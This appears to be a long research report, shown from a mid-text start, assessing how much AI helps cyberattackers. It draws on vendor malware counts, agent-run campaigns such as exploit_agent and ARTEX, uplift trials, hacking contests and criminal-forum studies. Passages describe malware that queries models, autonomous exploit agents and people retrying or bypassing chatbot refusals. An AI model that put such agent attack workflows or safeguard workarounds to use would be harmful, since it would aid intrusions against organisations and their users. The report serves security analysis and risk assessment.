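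In the other three cases, one attacker used the coding assistant Cursor to develop tools for avoiding detection, another deployed crude ransomware that may have come from a model, and a third built the Slack-controlled program with Claude. The analysts added these three cases by hand, along with a fourth, a fake Claude site.

So the tags caught 34 of the 35 known cases in which attackers abused an AI brand, and none of the three in which they used AI. Sophos does not say whether software or people applied the tags, but the 27 incidental keywords suggest that the tagging relied partly on AI names, which would explain the result. A fake Claude installer has "Claude" in its file name or web address, whereas a program that Claude wrote usually looks like any other program. Nothing Huntress published shows the name of an AI product in the 3 June script, so a system that relied on such names would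 probably have missed it too.

Three is therefore a minimum. The analysts learned of these cases because they were examining them closely for other reasons, and nobody appears to have checked the year's untagged cases for AI-written tools. Even the minimum is slightly uncertain, since Sophos rates the ransomware case only as possible. Sophos also doesn't say how many cases it handled in total, so its count, like Arctic Wolf's count of files, can't be turned into a percentage.

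### Why the two counts differ

A malware file can sit in a repository without ever being used against anyone, like most of the samples in Unit 42's collection. Many intrusions, meanwhile, involve no new malware, because the attackers log in with stolen passwords and use standard administration tools. Sophos also tries to stop attacks early, so the count of AI-written scripts leaves out attacks that ended before the intruder ran a script.

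The firms also had different aims. Arctic Wolf searched for traces of AI and found many. Sophos' staff were responding to break-ins, and getting an intruder out rarely depends on knowing who or what wrote each script.

Arctic Wolf's figure is too high as a measure of attacks because it includes files that never harmed anyone, while Sophos' is too low because it leaves out attacks in which nobody noticed the AI. The true figure could be almost anywhere between them. Both firms' material supports the conclusion that many people use models to write malware, but that only a few confirmed cases of such malware have turned up in customers' networks.

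### What attackers ask chatbots for

AI companies have a different kind of evidence, because they can see what people type. Google reported in May 2026 that attackers, like other users, most often use models for research and for troubleshooting tasks they are already working on. Some asked for the hierarchy of a large company's finance or security department, which would help them write a convincing message to the right person. One tried to find out the exact make and model of a target's computer.

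The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test programs that exploit them. The Chinese group APT27 used Google's Gemini to speed up work on an application that probably managed a network of relays for disguising where traffic came from. Propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used models to help with political satire and other material, though Google saw no breakthrough in their campaigns.

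On this evidence, writing malware is one of many ways attackers use AI, and probably not the main one. But Google gives no figures for its ranking and sees only the requests made to its own models. An attacker has good reason to use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed to write ransomware, but can ask any chatbot for a company's organisation chart. Malware may therefore make up a larger share of attackers' AI use than providers can see.

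### Malware that queries a model

Malware that contacts an AI model while it runs has received more attention than the number of cases justifies. The Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw it in 2025 and called it "still nascent". Three programs suggest what attackers want from it.

LAMEHUG appeared in a phishing campaign that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. The program used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. The team linked the campaign with medium confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

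PROMPTSPY is malware that gives an attacker control of an Android phone. It uses Gemini to interpret what is on the screen and operate the phone. Malware would otherwise need a person to do this, or instructions written in advance for each type of phone. The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY. Google has since disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, and says no app on Google Play contains it.

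CLOSEDQUORUM steals passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. It has no built-in way for a person to give it orders once it is running, so its four AI models control what it does. Cisco Talos found links to a criminal forum where people discussed credit-card fraud, according to TechSpot, but could not establish who made the program or whether anyone had used it on a real victim.

Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, told Wired that LAMEHUG had led him to expect a boom in similar malware. About a year later, he could find only about nine named families, a few of which were researchers' demonstrations. He then developed a search tool that found about 20 more samples. By the summer of 2026, Sophos had not confirmed any cases in its own data.

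Arctic Wolf's figures are very different. About 8% of its files, or roughly 1,800, showed signs of contacting a model, and about 7% contained an access key for a model service. Much of the gap probably comes from how the programs were counted. A family can include hundreds of nearly identical files, and Arctic Wolf had written rules specifically to find programs of this type. Its analysts also describe most of what they saw as primitive, using the model only to invent names or compose messages. Such programs have little in common with CLOSEDQUORUM.

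Attackers have practical reasons not to make malware depend on an AI model. A program that needs an outside service stops working when the provider closes the account, as Google did with the one PROMPTSPY used. And in most thefts, the attacker already knows what the program should look for, so it doesn't need a model to decide.

### Attacks run by agents

Attackers' use of AI agents has developed quickly. In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were beginning to show interest in building agents. In May, it reported that a suspected Chinese group had used two agent programs against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

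In its report of 8 September, Google described a financially motivated intruder who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems some months earlier. From there, the intruder set up several agents using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and prepared instructions. The agents searched other organisations' systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and access keys, and dealt with errors on their own. Planning, building and carrying out the campaign took less than six hours, and the intruder obtained thousands of credentials. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers were struck by how fast the agents worked and how little supervision they needed, though they saw nothing new in the technique.

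The same report contained more modest examples. Google found an open server with a platform for gathering information about targets, which held more than 23,800 stolen secrets such as passwords and keys. A Chinese espionage group had tried to build an agent that could examine a target and decide what to do next, but had not succeeded. Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully automatic system to find unknown flaws and exploit them against real targets.

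By 16 November, Google thought attackers had crossed a threshold. Its analysts had found another open server, which held a system they called exploit_agent. When a software maker publishes a patch, this system works out which flaw the patch repairs, writes an exploit for it, and runs the exploit against sites that haven't installed the patch. The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in Russian suggested who had set it up, and the stolen data pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

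Press reports disagreed about how much of the operation was automated. Otto (2026) wrote in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that no human had been involved at any stage of the intrusion. Markovic (2026) made a narrower claim in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, that the operation no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the passage of Google's report that both articles quote is about finding and exploiting flaws, which gets an attacker into a system. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping control of websites, and neither article shows that an AI decided when to use them. Somebody also had to build the system and presumably chose the French sites.

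The finding is compatible with what Google said in September, since exploit_agent works from flaws that software makers have already found and fixed. Organisations that install patches quickly have much less to fear from it than from a system that finds unknown flaws, though they have less time to install those patches than they used to.

Google also said that the agents follow the usual methods, such as using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched software, and that at this stage they "trade stealth for velocity", which makes them easier to notice. Much of what models produce doesn't work. For example, two flaws in PHP, a language many websites are written in, were patched on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most were useless and probably AI-generated.

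Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may explain the increase, because models have become good at finding flaws. But defenders also have better tools for noticing such attacks, which would raise the count too, since it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. One month's figure isn't enough to separate the two effects.

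Other companies have described larger campaigns. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), Microsoft found that the agents in the ConnectWise attack tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first approaching an organisation. The security firm CrowdStrike attributed an October campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, to a Chinese group using the agent tool ARTEX. The group planted malware at nine of them, fewer than one in twenty. That success rate may still be good enough for attackers, because an agent lets them make each attempt with so little effort.

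### The official warnings of autumn 2026

On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. The warning rested mainly on the fact that software makers were using AI to find and repair far more flaws than before. Attackers could presumably find these flaws too. But Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

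Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements conflict only partly, because the earlier one was about the flood of newly discovered flaws, while the later one was about weaknesses that had been around for years, such as forgotten access keys, which AI agents can now find in minutes. The agency stressed that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers' costs have also fallen. The agency attributes this largely to widely available agent software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

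Of the official statements, this one ties a rise to AI most directly, but partly by definition, since it describes a rise in attacks that use AI. The total number of attacks may not have risen. If someone who used to run scanning tools by hand now leaves the job to an agent, the number of AI-assisted attacks goes up by one and the total stays the same. The NCSC clearly expects AI to do more than replace manual work in this way. It says agents are faster, more thorough and cheaper to run on a large scale than people, and the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity. But Martin's article gives no number for the rise.

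In early December, CISA, which protects US government networks and critical infrastructure, said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agent software at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It gave no total and did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins. Like its British counterpart, it said that the software changes the pace of attacks but not the techniques.

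On 5 December the FBI warned of "SI-enabled" campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world, under way since at least October. SI stands for "super intelligence". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires this term in place of "artificial intelligence", so it does not mean that the attackers have a more advanced kind of AI. The FBI did not name victims or perpetrators or say how many incidents there were.

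The warning extended an alert of 13 November about ARTEX to agent software in general. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, writes that such tools automate every step from the first scan to the theft of data. The Hacker News adds that people still direct them. Both can be true, because a person may choose the targets and supervise while the software carries out the attack. The FBI says AI is changing how attackers work but does not estimate how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

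The closest available measure of how often attackers use AI is a count of ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. The Hacker News reports 8,427 of them between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the tool was removed from GitHub on 8 October, so the removal evidently did not stop it from spreading. But researchers and professional testers also run ARTEX, and the count doesn't show how many panels belong to criminals or how often their owners attack anyone.

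The NCSC's statement of 24 November and the American warnings are all about agents. None of them gives a figure for AI-written malware of the kind Huntress described in July, and none attributes the autumn's incidents to it. Some of these attacks do involve model-written code, since exploit_agent writes its own exploits, and Symantec's retail case shows that an intruder can get new scripts from a model during a break-in. CrowdStrike's nine victims had malware on their systems, but the published account doesn't say who or what wrote it. An attacker who asked a chatbot for a network-mapping script in June could by November leave the whole task to an agent, which may write a similar script along the way. Officials would then record an agent attack, and the script would not be counted as AI-written malware.

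## Does AI help unskilled people in controlled tests?

Counts of AI-assisted attacks can't show whether AI made a difference, because nobody sees how the same attackers would have done without it. An experiment can supply that comparison. Researchers give similar people the same tasks, let only some of them use AI, and measure how much better those people do, which is called the uplift.

### How researchers measure uplift

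Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles performance. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as the most serious warning sign, because the model has enabled someone to do a task they couldn't do without it.

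The ratio is a poor measure of AI's effect unless the two groups are otherwise comparable. A randomised trial assigns access to AI by chance, so the groups should be alike on average in skill and motivation. If people chose for themselves, those who are good with computers would probably choose AI more often, and some of what they achieved through skill would be mistaken for an effect of AI.

The result depends just as much on the comparison group's tools. In a hypothetical test, half of the novices with a chatbot complete a task. Their success rate is 10 times the comparison group's if only 5% of that group succeed with no help, 1.25 times if 40% succeed with a search engine and tools that anyone can download, and about 1.1 times if 45% succeed with last year's chatbot.

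A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with older models. Testing Huntress' claim that AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime requires comparing chatbots with what novices could use before them, including free tools such as BloodHound.

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of such trials, based on interviews with 16 people who had run them. Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives. Members of the comparison group can cheat by using a chatbot. Providers change their models without notice, and one interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests. Another expected people who had never used AI to gain little from it at first, but much more after six months of practice.

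### RAND's trial with the models of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial to measure how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran the trial, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available when the trial began.

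The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises. In these, the organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and contestants prove they have broken in by finding it. The participants faced three attack chains, each of which required them to complete a series of steps.

AI made no clear difference to how many people completed a whole chain. Its estimated effect was generally not statistically significant, either for novices or for participants with a technical background. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

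Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, rather than helping equally at every step. If so, AI of this kind would increase the number of people who attempt an attack more than the number who complete one. That would lower the barrier to entry, but it would not make novices "highly capable", to use Huntress's phrase.

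Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. Random assignment made the full groups comparable but did not ensure that the finishers were. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the trial compared their times with those of stronger novices who finished without it.

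The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants, about 16 people, needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped with their safeguards on, which may be less than they could have helped without them.

### What "not significant" means with 157 people

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, by convention less than 5% of the time. Whether a real effect passes this test depends heavily on the number of participants, and dividing 157 people by AI access and skill leaves few in each group.

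Suppose, for illustration, that half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 48% of those with AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 30% of those without. The gain would be 18 points, but the 95% interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, would run from about −3 to +39 points. At the low end, AI slightly hinders novices, and at the high end it more than doubles their success rate. A trial with this result would be too small to show whether AI helps novices.

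To show that AI makes no important difference, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude every gain that would worry them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend formally testing for this instead of reporting "no significant difference". They also argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. If that effect were the 18 points in the example, the trial would need about 370 novices instead of 78.

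Whether novices gain more than technical participants is even less certain, because the comparison is between two uncertain estimates. With similar assumptions for the technical group, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 31 points in either direction. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for a larger gain among novices as limited.

On the harder chains, where nearly everyone fails, a trial can't distinguish a model that doesn't help from one that helps a great deal but not enough for people to finish. Suppose a novice has a 30% chance of getting through each step of a five-step chain. The chance of completing all five is about 0.2%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 50%, the chance of completing the chain is still only about 3%. Of 39 people with AI, about one would be expected to finish, so nearly everyone in both groups would fail.

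Even a 3% success rate could still matter outside the trial. If 10,000 people tried, 300 would become successful attackers at that rate, compared with about 24 without AI.

### Novices with code from a model

A smaller study tested something closer to the July warning, namely what novices can do with model-written code. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt. They recorded 101 attempts by 38 novices, some with code from mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. The internet is a suitable baseline because script kiddies have always relied on what other people put online.

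Each task had several steps. Novices with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The result is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but the average benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two steps. Novices could also get further without finishing the task.

Counting steps measures progress that RAND's completion rates miss. In the invented five-step chain, a novice who gets stuck at the fourth step instead of the second has made progress, but a completion rate records a failure either way. This difference in measurement may be why the smaller study found a significant effect and the larger one generally did not, although the tasks and the form of help also differed.

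Che and colleagues also analysed the data by estimating the effect for each task and combining the eight estimates. This gave a 0.59 chance that a randomly chosen attempt with AI-written code gets further than a randomly chosen attempt without it, with ties normally counting as half. If the code made no difference, the figure would be 0.5. The 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 0.72, so the result is inconclusive and fits a clear advantage, no effect or a slight disadvantage.

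The two analyses are compatible. The first used all 101 attempts, while the second combined results from only eight tasks, which Che and colleagues give as the reason for its wide interval. The novices with AI-written code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 7% of the time, which is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

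The weaker participants seemed to gain most. Among people who had worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed on average 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who rank low after a few attempts have often had bad luck and tend to do better on other attempts even without help. But RAND's estimates also suggested a larger gain for novices, so the pattern may well be real.

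Together, the two studies make it likely that the chatbots of 2025 helped novices a little, mostly with getting started. They give no sign that chatbots enabled many novices to carry out a whole attack.

### RAND's retest with an agent

On 25 June 2026, two weeks before Huntress published its warning, RAND reported that an AI agent had solved every challenge from RAND's earlier trial, each in under an hour. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were available to the public in April 2026. Using the models cost less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder chains.

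The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person supervised it and had to step in only when a program stopped responding.

Agents change the conclusion because they do work that a chatbot leaves to the user. A chatbot gives advice and code, but a person has to understand the advice, run the code, notice what went wrong, describe it to the chatbot and decide what to try next. A novice can fail at any of these steps, even if the model can produce the right answer. An agent runs the code itself, reads the error and tries again, so the novice's lack of skill matters much less.

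Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, describes a growing gap between skill and ability in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026). Breaking into a computer once required understanding it, and he expects AI to dramatically increase the number of attackers who lack that understanding. Sperisen and colleagues point out that Claude Code can write and run the kind of malicious code that script kiddies, or unskilled attackers, used to get from better programmers, and can do so on demand.

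The uplift on the harder chains would now be close to infinite by Vaccaro and colleagues' measure, since people without AI almost never finished them. But no novices took part in the retest. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. RAND's trial tested people alone and people with chatbots, and its retest tested an agent that researchers had set up. The results don't directly show that a novice would do as well with the agent, but that is a reasonable inference when the instructions required no expertise.

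People don't always get the best results a model can produce. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it, but that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. An agent gives a novice fewer chances to spoil the result. The novice still has to install the agent, which Sperisen and colleagues admit some people may find daunting. A chatbot can explain how to do it, though.

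The time and cost figures may also be slightly too low, because in one case a model found and used the progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers' agents could benefit in the same way from systems that an earlier intruder had partly compromised.

### A better model or less work for the person?

Between its studies, RAND replaced the 2025 models with newer ones and replaced a person using a chatbot with an agent. The results alone can't show which change mattered more.

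*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people who could use an AI assistant with AI agents running on the same Anthropic models. The 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, competed in a 24-hour contest at a university, and the researchers separately gave the agents the same 17 new challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, in about four hours of running time and for less than $100.

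One of the agents ran on Opus 4.1, a model RAND used in its trial, and would have come fifth. This is only weak evidence, because the challenges were different from RAND's, but RAND's participants may have been unable to make full use of the model's hacking ability.

Records of 2,299 chat messages show how participants hindered the AI. Before the contest, most said they preferred to understand code before running it. During the contest, they typically sent back the output of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought such users were merely passing messages between the AI and the computer. An agent does the same job without the delay and without leaving out details the model needs.

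Skill still mattered when people used the assistant. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to it, compared with 27% for those with less. The weakest teams often resubmitted the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer, but this rarely worked. Among people who knew little about hacking, 91% of those who knew a lot about AI solved several challenges, while 85% of those who also knew little about AI solved one or none. These figures don't measure uplift, because the groups were small, participants rated their own knowledge, and there was no comparison group without AI. But they suggest that knowing how to use a model can partly replace knowing how to hack.

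The model's quality also mattered. The agent that scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 scored only 1,100 with Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. So RAND's retest probably succeeded because of both changes.

Models have kept improving since. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, the length would roughly triple in the eight months between the models of August 2025 and those of April 2026, and would reach about ten times its August 2025 level by December 2026. Human trials take months to plan and run, so the models they test are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

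### What hacking contests add

Nobody seems to have published a newer randomised trial with novices, or one that gave novices an agent. Public hacking contests have more participants, but the teams decide whether to use AI. The training company Hack The Box held one called NeuroGrid in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

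Two articles about the same hacking contest point to opposite conclusions about whether AI helps less skilled teams most. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, which seems to add to the evidence that AI helps the weak most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) instead reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones.

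The contest can't establish whether AI helps unskilled people. A team's rank depends on how much it solved, so a low-ranked team may consist of skilled people who lost interest after an hour. Ratios also make small differences look large. A team that solves three challenges instead of one triples its result but still leaves 33 unsolved. People who can connect an agent to a contest platform also probably know more about computers than the average entrant.

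In the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box's 2026 contest for corporate and other security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, but only 33 of the top 100 did. Pogorelec notes that the teams using agents were the ones that least needed help. The results show that the ability to use AI and the willingness to do so are separate questions, but they provide little evidence of how much an agent would help a weak team, because strong teams may simply adopt new tools sooner.

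### Targets that don't fight back

All these tests are easier than a real attack in some ways. A capture-the-flag contestant knows that a solution exists, and finding the flag confirms success. Real intruders have to choose a victim, find out whether there is a way in, and recognise what is worth stealing. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) reported that organisations testing the strongest hacking models on real systems thought they might still need significant human expertise to operate the models well.

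RAND's targets were also passive. Nobody watched for the attack, cut off the intruder's access or repaired the flaw while the agent worked. An agent can make a lot of noise in such a test without consequence, but on a monitored network that noise may trigger an alarm within minutes. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders, and that tests without them leave out the help AI gives defenders.

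It is unclear how much that help offsets the attackers' gains. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, adding defenders to the tests would lower the agents' success rates, but by less than if defenders could use AI as freely.

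Newer models have overcome one of these limits. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a novice using the public versions should not expect the same result. Attackers can also test against automatic security controls more easily than against people who notice an intruder and respond.

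The tests are also limited as evidence about the July warning because most of them are not about writing malware. RAND's challenges dealt with networks, operating systems and software flaws, and the hard part was usually getting in or gaining more control. The intruder of 3 June already had a working password and got a script from a model that listed the contents of a directory. The chatbots of 2025 could easily write such a script.

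Che and colleagues came closest to testing Huntress' claim, because they gave novices code and observed how far the novices got with it. In a direct test, novices would start with a valid login, as the June attacker did, but on a practice network. Some would have a chatbot, some an agent, and some only the free tools that intruders have used for years. A security team would monitor the network as usual.

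## Do unskilled criminals use it in practice?

People who want to learn computer crime have been able to use chatbots since late 2022, and many discuss their attempts on forums where people also trade stolen data, tools and advice. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied those discussions and found little sign that AI had turned beginners into capable attackers. Their main advice to industry, policymakers and police is "don't panic". But Amazon and Anthropic have described attackers of modest ability who used AI to do things that seemed beyond them, and police in Japan and South Korea have arrested people who used it, several of them teenagers.

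### What people say on criminal forums

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB collection holds more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and found 97,895 discussions that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

Software sorted these discussions into topics, and two researchers read 3,203 of them closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics. A language model selected the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about vibe coding or "vibe hacking", its criminal counterpart. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples were essential because the model's selection consisted mostly of long debates about vibe coding, which are rare on the forums, and was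 misleading on its own. The model selected only 2.7% of all the discussions, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant.

Most of the users who reported good results could already program, and many used chatbots for their day jobs or hobbies. One had tried ten scripts from the internet for listing new emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked immediately. Others warned that people who don't understand code can't tell which part has broken and will struggle even to ask a chatbot to fix it. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. When one user posted a chatbot-based recipe for disguising malware, another mocked it as something threat analysts could easily handle.

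Beginners found vibe coding of little use compared with the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. AI made more difference to fraud and to schemes that already depended on automation, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, running social media bots and deceiving people in online romances. Even there, users described a lot of manual work. Some complained that AI had hurt their business, because Google's AI summaries took away their visitors and lonely people now talked to chatbots instead.

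Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026, two days after Huntress published its warning. From January on, forum users adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, much as legitimate companies did. They still used it mostly for the general programming that any online business needs, and beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Other users announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

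The update is based on weaker evidence than the original study. The researchers read 575 discussions for it, but a language model had selected 548 of them, and this method had produced misleading results before. That method could exaggerate the spread of vibe coding, although a simple count of discussions mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026. It is less likely to have missed successful beginners, since discussions about vibe coding are where one would expect to find them.

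### The price of a ready-made tool

Hughes and colleagues explain their findings mainly by how the criminal market works. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the few people who broke into computers built their own tools. Later, skilled programmers sold tools and charged for help using them. Eventually many sellers ran the tools themselves and sold the result as a service. A beginner can now rent a network of hijacked computers or buy access to a system someone else has broken into. People share scripts for free once they no longer work well enough to sell. Most people can therefore commit computer crime without writing any code.

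If beginners can already buy working malware, a chatbot can't be worth much more to them than the tool it replaces. For example, if a working script costs $50, a chatbot that writes one saves the beginner at most $50, and less if they have to spend an evening fixing the code.

The time AI can save is similarly limited. If programming were 5% of the work in a crime and AI made it ten times faster (both figures are invented), the criminal would still have 95.5% of the work to do. Even a model that wrote perfect code instantly would leave 95%. The rest is what Hughes and colleagues call "boring" work, such as administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into money. Competition limits the gains further, because a scheme pays less when many people try it at once.

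Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued forums for the company of other hackers and the identity that came with it, as well as for information. Chatbots don't offer that company or identity, so the researchers doubt that many people will learn to hack from a chatbot alone.

The economic argument is most convincing for crimes that many people commit in the same way, because those crimes have a market in ready-made tools. Someone who finds a flaw in one company's website probably can't buy a program that exploits it. The argument also depends on AI doing only the programming. If an agent also manages servers and sorts stolen data, it takes over some of the boring work, and AI speeds up a larger share of the whole job.

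Hughes and colleagues use the name "Stand-Alone Complex", from a Japanese animated series, for a future in which anyone can run a criminal gang consisting largely of software. In a milder future they call "vibercrime", chatbots make it easier to get into cybercrime but leave the business much as it was. They saw elements of both in the forum data, in far more mundane forms than the names suggest. Up to mid-2026, the forum users who discussed agents mostly had them do administrative chores and run bots.

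### The chatbots sold to criminals

In 2023, sellers on the forums began offering their own chatbots, of which WormGPT became the best known. They promised a model without safeguards, often with extra training on hacking material. Security companies and the press gave these products a lot of attention, but discussion of them has declined since early 2024. Most users who want an unrestricted model now try to get around the safeguards of mainstream ones.

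Many forum users asked for free access to these chatbots, and those who got it enjoyed seeing them discuss forbidden subjects. Few wrote about making anything with them, and many reviews were poor. Even WormGPT always appeared in fewer than 25 discussions at any one time. One much-reported product soon left the market, and people who said they had developed it wrote in 2024 that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a publicly available model, and that ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed would do at least as well. Hughes and colleagues reword their quotations to protect users' identities, so the phrase may not be exact.

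They also summarise two earlier studies. Lin and colleagues examined 212 such services in 2023, all built on eight underlying models, and got them to produce basic malicious code and fraudulent emails. Dupont and colleagues analysed 160 forum discussions and found very little successful use of chatbots made for crime. Sales of these products therefore show that beginners wanted AI's help, but not that they got much of it. Beginners may also find a weak model that never refuses less useful than a strong one that sometimes does.

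### Modest skill and many victims

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has published the most detailed case on the other side. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a very small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check, and AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices. The attacker then entered the networks of several organisations, copied all the login data from their Active Directory systems and tried to reach their backups, which ransomware gangs often do before locking files.

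AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium, based on plans, notes and victims' data that the attacker had left on a server anyone could read. These are better evidence of skill than the style of some code. AI had produced detailed attack plans, with time estimates and expected success rates. In one case the attacker gave a chatbot the complete layout of a victim's network, including passwords, and asked for a plan to get further into it. The notes show that anything beyond the simplest route usually failed, often because the victim had fixed the flaw, and that the attacker could not work out an alternative. When a target proved difficult, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

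The 600 firewalls are weaker evidence of what AI added, because programs that try common passwords on one device after another existed long before chatbots, and some victims owned several of the devices. The intrusions behind the firewalls are better evidence, because they required a series of different steps in unfamiliar networks. AWS believes an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That seems plausible for the many custom programs the attacker used, but the attacker did much of the work inside the networks with free hacking tools, and nobody knows what the attacker could have done with those tools alone. The attacker's skill was also rated low to medium, which doesn't describe a complete novice.

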